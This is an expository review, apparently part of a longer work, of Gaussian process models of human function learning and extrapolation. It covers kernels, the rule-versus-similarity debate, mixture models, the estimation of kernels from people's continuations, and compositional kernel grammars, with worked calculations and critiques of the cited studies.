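The chains suggest that people favour rising lines, but a full prior over functions must also cover the curves that no chain settled on. Griffiths and colleagues proposed such a prior for human learners in 2008, using Gaussian processes, which statisticians already used to fit curves. Lucas and colleagues extended it in 2015. Both groups worked out what an ideal learner with these expectations would answer, but did not specify the mental steps a person takes to reach an answer. Their work changed the debate between rules and similarity because the same Gaussian process can be interpreted as learning a rule or as generalising by similarity.

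### A prior over straight lines

For a learner who considers only lines, y = b₀ + b₁x, a prior over lines is a prior over the two numbers b₀ and b₁. If the learner gives them independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, very steep lines are possible but improbable.

The learner now sees that 1 goes with 1 and 2 goes with 2. If the outputs are exact, only the line y = x survives, and the prediction at x = 4 is 4. If the outputs contain noise with variance σ², the learner has to weigh the examples against the prior, and the most probable line is the one that minimises

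Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ)² + σ²(b₀² + b₁²).

The sum is the squared error, and the other term penalizes coefficients that are far from zero. For σ² = 1, the minimum satisfies 3b₀ + 3b₁ = 3 and 3b₀ + 6b₁ = 5, so b₀ = 1/3 and b₁ = 2/3, and the prediction at 4 drops to 3. This method is called Bayesian linear regression. It can also fit curves, because the learner can add a term b₂x², or any other fixed function of x with its own coefficient, without changing the form of the calculation.

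### The same prediction without a line

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the outputs at all possible inputs. A mean function and a kernel specify the process. The mean function gives the average output at each input before any data are observed, and is usually zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′.

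The prior over lines is already a Gaussian process. The outputs b₀ + b₁x and b₀ + b₁x′ vary together because they share coefficients, and averaging their product over the prior gives their covariance, k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′.

With a prior mean of zero, the prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of the outputs already seen, and its uncertainty has an equally short formula:

mean = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

variance = k(x, x) − Σᵢ wᵢk(x, xᵢ)

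The weights come from one equation for each training input xⱼ:

Σᵢ wᵢk(xᵢ, xⱼ) + σ²wⱼ = k(x, xⱼ).

In matrix notation, the mean is k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where K holds the kernel values between training inputs and k* holds those between the new input and the training inputs.

The kernel 1 + xx′ gives linear predictions without calculating a slope or intercept. For the noise-free pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a new input of 4, the weights on the two observed outputs satisfy 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 5 and 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 9. The weights are −2 and 3, so the prediction is −2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 4. The variance is 17 − (−2 × 5 + 3 × 9) = 0, because two exact points determine a line. With a noise variance of 1, the weights become 1/3 and 4/3 and the prediction is 3, as in the earlier calculation.

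The RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), produces smooth curves instead of lines. Its length ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the output can change much. With ℓ = 1, the kernel values are 0.607 between the two training inputs, 0.011 between 4 and 1, and 0.135 between 4 and 2. The weights are −0.11 and 0.20, and the prediction is 0.29, close to the prior mean of zero because 4 is so unlike 1 and 2.

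| Kernel | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 4 | Standard deviation at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + xx′ | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| RBF, length 1 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| RBF, length 3 | 1.52 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| RBF, length 10 | 1.50 | 3.88 | 0.04 |

All four rows fit the two pairs exactly. Their predictions differ by at most 0.15 between the pairs, but by 3.7 two units beyond them. With a long length, the RBF kernel predicts almost the same values as the line kernel near the data, but not far from it. At an input of 40, even the RBF kernel of length 10 predicts 0.02.

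On the same two pairs, ALM with a narrow spillover predicts 2 at an input of 4 because it repeats the output of the nearest example, while EXAM predicts 4. The RBF kernel behaves differently from ALM, although both assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs.

### Any set of rules gives a kernel, and any kernel gives rules

What worked for two coefficients works for any list of rules. Let the learner's function be

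f(x) = b₁φ₁(x) + b₂φ₂(x) + …

where each φ is a fixed rule, such as x², and the coefficients have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variances s₁², s₂² and so on. The outputs at x and x′ then have the covariance

k(x, x′) = s₁²φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + s₂²φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

A larger variance means the learner expects the rule to play a larger part. A learner who adjusts the coefficients of these rules will make the same predictions from any data as one who only compares inputs using this kernel.

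The converse also holds. By a result called Mercer's theorem, every kernel breaks down into a sum of this form, though the sum may have infinitely many terms. For the RBF kernel of length 1, a short calculation is enough. Expanding the square gives

exp(−(x − x′)²/2) = e^(−x²/2) · e^(−x′²/2) · e^(xx′),

and e^(xx′) is the sum of (xx′)ⁿ/n! over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The kernel therefore corresponds to the endless list of rules φₙ(x) = xⁿe^(−x²/2)/√(n!), each with a variance of 1.

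This list also explains the prediction of 0.29 in terms of rules. Rule n is strongest at x = √n, so rule 16 is the strongest at an input of 4. Rule 16 is almost zero at 1 and 2, so the two examples give almost no information about its coefficient, which stays near its prior mean of zero. The same is true of most of the rules near it on the list.

Lucas and colleagues could therefore place the older models in one framework. The rule models of Carroll and of Koh and Meyer are forms of Bayesian linear regression. The 2005 hybrids nearly are too, since gradient descent with a penalty finds the most probable function step by step. ALM belongs on the similarity side, but the match is looser. In 2008 Griffiths and colleagues wrote that ALM had no direct formal correspondence to a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, and the different answers at an input of 4 support this.

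The equivalence covers only weighted sums of fixed rules with Gaussian priors on the weights. It leaves out a learner who is unsure of b in e^(bx), because b is inside the rule and isn't a weight. The equivalence also uses "similarity" in a sense few people would recognize. For example, the kernel 1 + xx′ gives 4 and 100 a value of 401, but gives 4 and itself only 17.

Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, write that the old debates have largely been settled in favour of such hybrids. That is true of what people predict, but if a rule and a kernel always give the same answers, no extrapolation experiment can show which one a person uses. Other evidence might, such as differences between people with good and poor memory for the examples.

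### Four kinds of function

The 2008 model assumes that the learner expects one of four types of function: a rising line, a falling line, a quadratic, or a smooth curve from an RBF kernel. Each type is a separate Gaussian process. On scales from 0 to 1, the rising lines vary around y = x and the falling lines around y = 1 − x. Griffiths and colleagues gave the four types prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. In 2015, Lucas and colleagues changed the weights to 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, which puts about 88 per cent of the prior on rising lines, 11 per cent on falling lines and 0.1 per cent on smooth curves.

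After seeing data, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the four predictions. For example, the two pairs above are 3.7 times as probable under the line kernel as under the RBF kernel of length 1. If the learner considers only these two kernels and starts with no preference, the line ends up with a probability of 0.79 and the average prediction at 4 is 3.2. If the line starts out 800 times as probable, as a rising line does relative to a smooth curve in the 2015 model, the average is 3.999.

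Enough data can overcome a prior that favors lines by a factor of 800. If the examples clearly follow a curve, each new one makes a line less credible, and the learner soon abandons it. So the prior dominates predictions far from the data, while the flexible RBF kernel can determine them inside the training range. Griffiths and colleagues wanted this combination because people extrapolate systematically but can learn nearly any smooth function between the examples.

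The kernels also have adjustable parameters, such as the length scale of the RBF kernel and the amount of noise. A random sampling procedure alternates 8,000 times between choosing a kernel type and adjusting its parameters.

### Several relations at once

The model so far learns one function, which gives one output for each input, so it can't account for the people in the 2004 experiments who answered as if two lines held at once. To allow this, Lucas and colleagues let each example belong to one of several relations, each with its own type of function. The learner doesn't know in advance how many relations there are. A new example joins an existing relation with a probability proportional to the number of examples already in it, and starts a new one with a probability proportional to a number α. If nine examples have split six and three and α is 1, the tenth joins the larger relation with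 probability 0.6, joins the smaller one with probability 0.3 and starts a third with probability 0.1.

This version, a mixture, treats examples the same way wherever they fall on the scale. In the fullest version, the local mixture, examples with similar inputs are also more likely to share a relation. The local mixture resembles POLE, which also uses different functions in different regions, but POLE's functions are all straight lines.

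Lucas and colleagues tested the models on the answers of 12 participants from the 2004 experiments, four from each, because the full data set was no longer available. In one experiment, the training data were pieces of two parallel lines with a gap between them, and many people gave answers in the gap that fitted one line or the other. The single-relation model matched the overall trend but not the jumps between lines. Both mixture models gave high probability to two separate answers for the same input, which matches the pattern in people's answers. Lucas and colleagues made the comparison by eye, plotting people's answers over a map of the model's probabilities. Twelve people are too few to show whether the model puts the right share of answers on each line.

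The mixture gives a probability to each answer, so it may be able to match the spread of human answers, which EXAM's single straight line can't do.

### How well the model fits

Lucas and colleagues tested the model on the 13 functions that McDaniel and Busemeyer used in 2005 to compare models' predictions of how hard functions are to learn. The figures are correlations between the model's errors and people's. The row without the cyclic function was recalculated from the published errors.

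| | ALM | Logistic hybrid | Single relation, four kernels | Local mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 functions | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| All but the cyclic function | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Rank order of all 13 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Average within each experiment | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Lucas and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that nearly all their Gaussian process models match people more closely than any of the 2005 models. The local mixture ties with the logistic hybrid on the pooled correlation, barely beats it on rank order, and trails ALM within experiments. A quadratic kernel alone scores 0.93, 0.82 and 0.98, as good as anything in the table above.

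Much of the pooled correlation comes from a single cyclic function. The model has no kernel for cyclic functions, so its error on this one is 0.31, compared with 0.11 or less on each of the other 12. People also did worst on this function, and this outlier raises the correlation. But people eventually learn cyclic functions, which the model never would.

For extrapolation, the comparison is with the average answers of the students in the 1997 experiment:

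| Correlation with people's extrapolations | Line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Local mixture | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| Mixture | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Single relation, four kernels | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
| Single relation, smooth curves only | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.921 |
| Single relation, lines only | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.277 |

EXAM scores slightly higher in every column. High scores on the line and the exponential are weak evidence for a model, because a model that can produce only straight lines scores 0.996 and 0.972 on them. The local mixture also scores 0.996 on the line, but it probably doesn't reproduce the students' low answers there. A learner that remembers 200 training pairs perfectly, with little noise, recovers the line almost exactly, so the prior's preference for y = x hardly changes the extrapolations.

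On the remaining function, the quadratic, the single-relation model with all four kernels does badly, scoring 0.513. In 2008, the same four kernels had scored 0.877 with different weights and looser assumptions about the kernels' parameters. The noise setting is probably the cause. Lucas and colleagues gave this model a noise variance of 0.05, which is a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inside the training range the students' hump falls by only 0.13 of the scale, so the model can treat the whole hump as noise around a line. With only the line and quadratic kernels and a noise variance of 0.01, the score was 0.942. A model's extrapolations can therefore depend as much on its assumed noise level as on the weight it gives each kind of function.

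Both papers stress that EXAM had an advantage because its two adjustable numbers were set separately for each of the three functions, six values in all. The Gaussian process model used a single setting throughout. But in 1997 DeLosh and colleagues set EXAM's numbers using only the students' training answers. In 2015 Lucas and colleagues tried up to 40 combinations of noise, smoothness and α for the Gaussian process model and kept the one that correlated best with people on the difficulty and extrapolation data together, so the fit included the extrapolations the model was later scored on. With so few combinations, this can't account for most of the model's agreement with people, but it removes much of the advantage the papers say EXAM had.

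### Chains that move too slowly

Lucas and colleagues also simulated the 2007 chains with the local mixture, with each simulated learner passing 50 answers to the next. Chains that began with a rising line kept it. The others drifted towards a rising line, and falling lines lasted longer than U-shaped curves or random pairs, as they had with people. During this drift, some simulated learners inferred a rising and a falling line at once, which also happened with people and with POLE but never with EXAM.

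The simulated chains took longer than the human ones to reach a rising line. Lucas and colleagues suggest that people may prefer rising lines more strongly than the model does, that they may dismiss some points as flukes, or that a few strongly biased individuals may have sped up the chains they were in.

A stronger preference for rising lines would speed up the simulated chains, but the model's prior would then no longer match the human results. The prior currently assigns rising lines a probability of 88 per cent, which is also the share of human chains that ended on them, as expected if people sample.

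Memory seems a better candidate. The model assumes perfect recall of all 50 pairs, which Lucas and colleagues call clearly false, and they set the noise variance to just 0.001 for the chains. People would have passed the function on much less accurately, so their chains would have drifted faster.

### Whether the kernels were chosen to fit

Lucas and colleagues included rising lines, falling lines and quadratics in the model because earlier experiments had shown that people learn these easily. They cite Brehmer, the 1997 extrapolations and the 2007 chains, then test the model on those same extrapolations and chains. They write that they did not fit the weights to human behaviour, but their appendix takes the ratio of 8 to 1 from the 2007 chains and the order of the smaller weights from the known order of difficulty. They included the mixture because of the 2004 experiments.

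The separate agreements are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Covering all the results with one prior was a test the model could have failed, and it passed only in part, because the noise and α needed new values for the chains and the 2004 data.

Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, gave the approach a harder test in their own experiment. They taught 33 people functions of two inputs, each shown as a horizontal bar. All 40 training examples lay on a single line through the square of possible inputs, but people were then tested on the whole square. Infinitely many surfaces pass through such examples, even among surfaces made only of flat pieces.

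The five functions were one input alone and the average, product, absolute difference and maximum of the two inputs. Most people's answers fitted the true function better than any alternative. Another version of each task rotated the function by 90 degrees, so that the maximum of x and y, for example, became the maximum of x and 1 − y. People did much worse on the rotated versions, except when the function was a single input. For the maximum, their average error was 0.130 on the rotated version and 0.046 on the original. A learner who extended flat pieces or compared distances would have found both versions equally hard.

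The 2008 model matched most of these answers with three added kernels, one each for the product, the difference and the maximum. The objection applies most clearly here, since those kernels are exactly the three curved functions in the experiment. The turned functions provide better evidence, because the model had no added kernels for them and still came close to people's confused answers by averaging over the functions it had. It clearly failed on the turned difference function, where it fitted the training examples perfectly with a stretched version of |x − y| and therefore gave extreme answers that people did not give.

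Lucas and colleagues respond to possible comparisons with EXAM by citing the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. A computational account, such as the Gaussian process model, describes the problem a learner faces and what a good solution would be. An algorithmic account, such as EXAM or POLE, describes the steps by which a mind reaches an answer. On this view, the two kinds of account don't compete. A person might approximate the ideal calculation using EXAM's stored points and slopes, and EXAM might then fit that person's judgments better because it would also capture the method's errors.

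That answers the complaint that EXAM fits slightly better, but not the complaint about the kernels, because the prior is part of the computational account. Lucas and colleagues took their approach from John Anderson's rational analysis, which explains behaviour as a good response to the environment. On that approach, the prior should come from how common each kind of function is in the world. They concede that they can't measure this, since any count would depend on which quantities people notice. As indirect support, they point out that much of everyday physics is linear, and that objects of a similar shape have heights roughly proportional to their widths. But if the prior is inferred from people's behaviour, showing that people behave as it implies mainly describes that behaviour rather than explaining it.

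A good description is still useful for comparing people with machines. An engineer can build an explicit prior into a learning system, or work out how far a trained network departs from it, since some networks with infinitely many hidden units are themselves Gaussian processes. The comparison depends on the prior being accurate, and in 2015 Wilson and colleagues, including Lucas, objected to how modellers had chosen their priors. Modellers had guessed which regularities people recognise, then checked the guesses mostly against average answers to lines, quadratics and logistic curves. Wilson and colleagues instead estimated the kernel directly from people's extrapolations.

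## 2015: estimating a kernel from people's extrapolations

A Gaussian process turns a kernel and some data into predictions. Wilson and colleagues worked backward, collecting the predictions people made from known data and then looking for the kernel that would have made those predictions likely.

### Scoring a kernel by people's answers

Statisticians usually choose a kernel by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a function drawn at random from the prior would produce the observed data. For n observed outputs y, a GP gives it exactly:

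log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures how well the outputs fit the covariances in K, and the second lowers the score of kernels that allow a wide variety of outputs. The earlier comparison, in which two pairs were 3.7 times as probable under the line kernel as under an RBF kernel, was a ratio of marginal likelihoods.

Wilson and colleagues scored kernels on people's answers instead. Suppose W people see the same training data y, and person j continues it with the outputs y*⁽ʲ⁾. The best kernel settings θ are those that maximise the product

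∏ⱼ p(y*⁽ʲ⁾ | y, k_θ), for j = 1 to W.

Each factor is the posterior predictive probability of one person's whole continuation. The method treats that continuation as a random sample from the person's posterior, as does the proof about chains of learners.

Take the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) again, and suppose three people answer 3.5, 3 and 2 at an input of 4. This table gives the logarithm of the probability density for the pairs and for the answers, using RBF kernels with a variance of 1 and no noise:

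| Length of the RBF kernel | The two pairs | The three answers, given the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.3 | −15.4 |
| 1 | −3.6 | −13.2 |
| 3 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| 10 | −50.8 | about −1,290 |

The pairs are about 17 times as probable with a length of 1 as with a length of 3, but the answers are about 10,000 times as probable with a length of 3 as with a length of 1. So the kernel that best explains the pairs need not be the one that best explains people's answers.

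The search also needs a family of kernels that can take many forms. Wilson and colleagues used the spectral mixture kernel, from Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*:

k(τ) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²τ²v_q) cos(2πτμ_q).

Here τ is the distance between two inputs, and each term is a wave that fades with distance. The weight w_q sets how much the term contributes, 1/μ_q is the wave's period, and 1/√v_q sets how far it extends before fading. A term with μ_q = 0 is an RBF kernel. With enough terms, the sum can approximate any stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the distance between inputs.

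Wilson and Adams fitted a spectral mixture kernel with ten terms to 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and predicted the next 301 months. Within the training range, this kernel and the standard ones gave nearly the same curve. Beyond it, only the spectral mixture kernel accurately continued the yearly cycle and the upward trend.

In the experiments with functions whose behaviour depends on position as well as distance, Wilson and colleagues computed the covariance directly from people's continuations. For any two test inputs, they averaged the product of each person's two answers and subtracted the product of the two average answers. In matrix form, this is YYᵀ/M − ȳȳᵀ for M people. The estimate assumes no formula for the kernel, but it describes only those test inputs after that training data, so it can't predict how people would continue a different curve.

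### Why one continuation is too few

With a single continuation and a known mean of zero, the estimated covariance between two outputs is their product. Each output's estimated variance is its square, so every estimated correlation is 1 or −1, whatever the true kernel is. Wilson and Adams point out that one draw carries essentially no information about the covariance without assumptions. The usual assumption is that the kernel is stationary, so all pairs of points the same distance apart can be treated as repeated measurements of the same covariance.

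Even then, one draw may not be enough. In a simulation, Wilson and colleagues drew 20 training points from a GP with an RBF kernel. They then sampled continuations of 20 points each from a second GP, whose two-term spectral mixture kernel they had deliberately not fitted to the training points. They tried to recover this second kernel from the continuations, starting from random settings with five terms. From one continuation, they recovered the fast variation but missed the slow. With 10 continuations and then 20, the estimate converged on the second kernel. The slow part presumably needs more samples because a short curve contains many small wiggles but perhaps only one slow swing.

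The estimate approached the kernel used to make the predictions rather than the one used to generate the data, as it should. But all the simulated continuations came from a single kernel, so the simulation doesn't test how the method performs when people differ.

### Continuing curves from known kernels

Wilson and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them noise-free curves on a plot, which reduced the demands on memory. Each person continued five curves drawn from the same kernel, one after another, and then the first curve again.

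Twenty people continued curves drawn from a rational quadratic kernel, whose correlations fall slowly with distance. One simple version is 1/(1 + τ²/2), where τ is the distance between inputs. At a distance of four, it gives a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.0003 for an RBF kernel with length-scale 1. The kernel estimated from people's first continuations already fell slowly, but the continuations varied a great deal. When people saw the same curve again, their continuations varied less, and the estimated overall variance was closer to the true one. The estimated long-range correlations were still too high, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that people have a strong prior bias towards long-range correlations.

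Wilson and colleagues also describe people as more confident by the end. One reviewer objected that nobody had asked participants how confident they were, and that the data show only that variability between people decreased. The objection is correct, but they did not address it in their published reply.

Only ten people continued a second set of curves, which came from the product of a spectral mixture kernel and a linear kernel. As they saw more curves, they seemed to expect linear trends, and their answers became more alike. The correlations estimated from all their answers resembled the true ones.

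Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate learning about the kernel from getting used to the task. Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Learn Functions*, ran three experiments that can separate them, because two groups practised on different functions and then answered the same test questions:

- In the first, with 81 people, the practice functions were 50 units higher for one group. That group's test answers were about 7 units higher.
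- In the second, 105 people practised on rising or falling trends and then saw a single point, which gives no information about slope. On average, each group's predictions on either side of the point followed the trend it had practised.
- In the third, 100 people practised on functions with a length-scale of 2 or 11. The first group's test answers went back towards the average, while the second group's continued the visible pattern further.

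Practicing on ten functions changed how people extrapolated the same data, so comparing a person with a network is fair only if the network has had the same practice or the person has had none.

### A sawtooth and a staircase

Wilson and colleagues next asked forty people to continue a sawtooth and a step function, in an order that varied between people. Standard kernels handle both functions badly because the functions jump.

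A clustering algorithm sorted people's continuations of the sawtooth into three groups, one of which continued the teeth. The predictions of a GP with a spectral mixture kernel, fitted to the same training data, soon returned to the prior mean. The GP had only a few teeth to learn from, and smooth waves fit sharp corners poorly. On the step function, this kernel produced some flat stretches and jumps but was overconfident, and the RBF kernel found little structure. Here, a standard learner's default extrapolation clearly differs from the one many readers would call intended.

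For the step function, Wilson and colleagues split the responses into two groups. The first contained responses that took between 50 and 200 seconds and moved by no more than 3 units, and they write that these "appeared reasonable". The curves in the second group jumped up and down rapidly. The cut-offs probably removed some careless answers, but they also make the result depend on the experimenters' view of a sensible continuation.

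The researchers then drew new curves using the covariances estimated from each group, and these resembled people's extrapolations. The resemblance was nearly guaranteed, because every such curve is the group's average plus a random mixture of its members' departures from that average. It shows that the calculation worked, but not that the kernel would predict anyone's next answer.

### How much simplicity people prefer

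Marginal likelihood automatically favors simple explanations, an effect often called Occam's razor. A model that can produce many different datasets has to spread its probability over them, so each one gets less than it would from a more restricted model that can also produce it. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, compare a line through the origin with a polynomial of 100 terms. Both can fit points on such a line, but the line model is much more likely to produce them from its prior. For the sequence 9, 15, 21, Wilson and colleagues calculate that 27 is millions of times more probable as the next number than 149.5, even if the rules that produce them start out equally likely.

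They tested whether people have the same preference by drawing a function from a GP with an RBF kernel and showing people five points from it with seven candidate curves. One curve was the true function, and another used the length-scale with the highest marginal likelihood. Two used longer length-scales, which make smoother curves, and three used shorter ones. For each of four such datasets, 50 people ranked the curves.

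People ranked the curve with the highest marginal likelihood first in 37 per cent of cases. They ranked the true function and the two smoother curves first in 15 to 18 per cent of cases each, and the three wigglier curves shared the rest. Random choice would put each curve first in 14 per cent of cases, so people chose the true function barely more often than chance. In one group of 50, 43 said their first choice was likely to have generated the data.

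Wilson and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that are too simple to ones that are too complex. Their choice of curves exaggerates this preference somewhat. If the offsets they report are natural logarithms, the smoother curves had length-scales 1.6 and 2.7 times the best one, and the wigglier curves had length-scales 0.37, 0.22 and 0.08 times the best. Two of the three wigglier curves were therefore further from the best fit than either smoother curve. The fair comparison is between the curves at 2.7 and 0.37 times the best length-scale, which are about equally far from it on a log scale, and people did prefer the smoother of those two.

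People also penalised smooth curves less than the marginal likelihood did. At least 15 per cent of them put one of the two smoother curves first, although it came last of the seven by marginal likelihood. The table of two pairs shows why the penalty can be so steep. A length-scale a tenth of the best one in the table lowers the log marginal likelihood only from −3.6 to −4.3, but one ten times as long lowers it to −50.8, because it implies that outputs one unit apart should be almost equal, which they aren't. The two rankings also measure slightly different things, since the marginal likelihood scores a length-scale by how probable it makes the five points, whereas people judged a single drawn curve by eye.

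Marginal likelihood is also a biased standard of fit. Wilson and colleagues found that, with few data, maximizing it overestimates the true length-scale on average. If nothing restricts the covariance matrix, the matrix with the highest marginal likelihood is the single-draw estimate, in which all correlations are 1 or −1, and a longer length-scale moves the matrix towards that extreme. So the most popular curve was probably already smoother than the true function.

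Marginal likelihood can also lead to overfitting. Wilson and Adams drew 100 points from a known kernel and fitted a spectral mixture to them. The fitted mixture had a log marginal likelihood of −133, higher than the −138 of the kernel that had produced the points. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data are under the prior, which can differ from how well the trained model will predict. They suggest scoring only the later data, given the earlier data. The product over people's continuations already has this form, since it conditions on the training data and leaves out how probable people would have found those data beforehand.

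### Treating a crowd as one learner

The product treats 20 people who each continue a curve once as one person who continues it 20 times. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely correct, since people have different biases, but they wanted to estimate the biases people share and needed many samples to do so.

Differences between people could by themselves produce the long-range correlations. Suppose each person's curve varies around a personal level, with a variance of 1 and an RBF kernel of length scale 1, and these levels have a variance of 0.5 across people. For one person, points four units apart have a correlation of 0.0003. Pooling everyone raises the correlation to 0.33, because people who are high at one point tend to be high at the other. The pooled correlation would be the same if each person picked a new level at random for every curve. People continued only one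 curve twice, which is too little repetition to tell the two cases apart.

A single GP also can't represent a split between two groups of people, because its prediction at any input has one peak, which would fall between the groups' answers. Wilson and colleagues avoided this for the sawtooth and the steps by clustering people first. But Li and colleagues found two peaks in some test answers, one near the average and one continuing the pattern, along with evidence that some people switched between the two strategies, so sorting those people into fixed types would not work.

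A group's answers can also look well informed when no member is. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as a cake's total baking time, given how long it had been in the oven. The median answers were close to those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, simulated people who each remembered only two cases. Each simulated person answered with the smallest remembered case that was at least as large as the current value, or guessed 30 per cent above the current value if neither case was large enough. The simulated medians fitted people's answers better than the Bayesian model did for six of the eight quantities. Likewise, a kernel estimated from 20 continuations could accurately describe the group but none of its members.

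Another reviewer objected to the title because there may be no single human kernel if each experiment gives a different one. Wilson and colleagues replied that people adapt their kernels to the data but that some properties, such as the slow fall in correlation, stay relatively fixed. Their evidence was two estimates from the same curve, which had been generated from a kernel whose correlation also falls slowly. The reviewer also suspected that people might be continuing a line in a picture rather than learning a function, and the paper's plots can't rule this out.

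A researcher can make the assumption of a shared distribution nearly true for networks by training many copies that differ only in their random starting weights. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) did this in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* and fitted one kernel to all the copies' predictions. When they trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves, the fitted kernel included higher frequencies as training went on, which matches earlier findings that such networks learn low frequencies first. Their product of likelihoods does not condition on the training data, so the kernel describes the functions the networks learn, not their bias before training. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* applies a similar analysis to language models and finds that rough kernels can score well simply because their predictions are spread widely.

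## 2016 to 2017: functions built from simpler functions

A kernel estimated from people's continuations describes how their answers vary, but it doesn't explain how someone makes sense of an unfamiliar curve. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) proposed that people break the curve into a few simple kinds of function they already know. Someone looking at a plot of monthly airline passenger numbers would recognise a rising trend and a yearly cycle, and continue both. Cognitive scientists call this ability compositionality, and had long used it to explain how people understand sentences and recognise objects.

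### Adding and multiplying kernels

The mathematics comes from Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*. Adding or multiplying two kernels always gives another valid kernel, so a small grammar can generate endless kernels from a few basic ones. At each step it takes any part of an expression and adds another basic kernel to it, or multiplies it by one. Schulz and colleagues used three basic kernels. If τ is the distance between x and x′ and each θ is an adjustable number, they are:

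- linear, (x − θ₁)(x′ − θ₁), which gives straight lines that cross zero at x = θ₁;
- RBF, θ₂² exp(−τ²/2θ₃²), which gives smooth curves;
- periodic, θ₄² exp(−2 sin²(πτθ₅)/θ₆²), which gives any shape that repeats exactly, once every 1/θ₅ units.

No kernel could appear twice in a combination, which left 14 options: the three basic kernels, six pairs, and five combinations of all three.

A draw from the sum of two kernels is a draw from each, added together, so linear plus periodic gives a wave on a slope. The product of the two gives a wave multiplied by (x − θ₁), because multiplying a function by (x − θ₁) multiplies the covariance of its outputs by exactly the linear kernel. Here are both for the line y = x and a wave that repeats every 4 units:

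| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Line plus wave | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Line times wave | 3 | −9 | 15 | −21 | 27 | −33 |

The sum climbs by 4 every cycle and its swings stay the same size. The product has no trend, but its swings keep growing.

Duvenaud and colleagues say that adding kernels is like "or" and multiplying them is like "and". With θ₁ = 0 and θ₄ = θ₆ = 1, the periodic kernel gives inputs 1 and 3 a covariance of only 0.14 because they are half a cycle apart, while the linear kernel gives them 3. The sum is 3.14, which is high because one covariance is high, but the product is 0.41, because a product is high only if both are. Multiplying by an RBF kernel makes a pattern local, so a periodic kernel times an RBF kernel gives a wave whose shape slowly changes.

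### How the data select a structure

Duvenaud and colleagues score each kernel by its marginal likelihood, with a penalty for the number of adjustable parameters. Their program fits every basic kernel to the data, keeps the best, tries every one-step extension of it, and repeats. On the carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, the first step produced a smooth curve that fitted the data but extrapolated poorly. The second step added a periodic part, which improved the extrapolation, and by the third step the extrapolation was reasonable. For the airline data, the program found a nearly straight trend and a yearly swing that grows in proportion to time.

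With only 14 kernels, a learner can score them all. Suppose the data are the first four outputs of line plus wave, 4, 0, 8 and 4, and the variances are 1 for the slope, 9 for the wave and 1 for the noise. These outputs are about 59 times as probable under the sum as under the product. A learner who considers only these two kernels, and starts with no preference, ends up 98 per cent sure of the sum. The two kernels extrapolate differently, since at an input of 9 the sum predicts 11.3 and the product predicts 15.2.

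Schulz and colleagues' main alternative was the spectral mixture kernel, which is flexible but has no separate part for a trend or a cycle. They also tested a plain RBF kernel.

### Choosing a continuation

In the first experiment, 52 people saw 20 curves drawn from the grammar. Each curve ran from 0 to 7, and people picked the best of three continuations up to 10, one from each type of kernel. They chose the compositional one 69 per cent of the time, the spectral mixture 17 per cent and the RBF 14 per cent. The compositional continuation was usually the most accurate, because the grammar had generated the curves. This result might therefore only mean that people extrapolate well.

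The next group of 65 people saw 20 curves drawn from a spectral mixture and had only two continuations to choose from, one compositional and one from a spectral mixture. They still chose the compositional one 68 per cent of the time. A network that continued these curves like their true source would therefore disagree with most of their choices. The preference is clearly large in both experiments, but the reported chi-squared values (591 and 173) are about what one gets by treating every choice as independent, even though each person made 20.

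People may not have seen the rival, the spectral mixture, at its best. Schulz and colleagues fitted their kernels' parameters to each curve, and a spectral mixture has three parameters for every wave, so some of its continuations may have looked poor because the fitting went wrong. Segert and Cohen (2021), who reused the grammar to train a network in *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*, warn that fitting a kernel's parameters often under-fits or gives unstable results. They avoided the problem by fixing the parameters at the values that had generated the curves.

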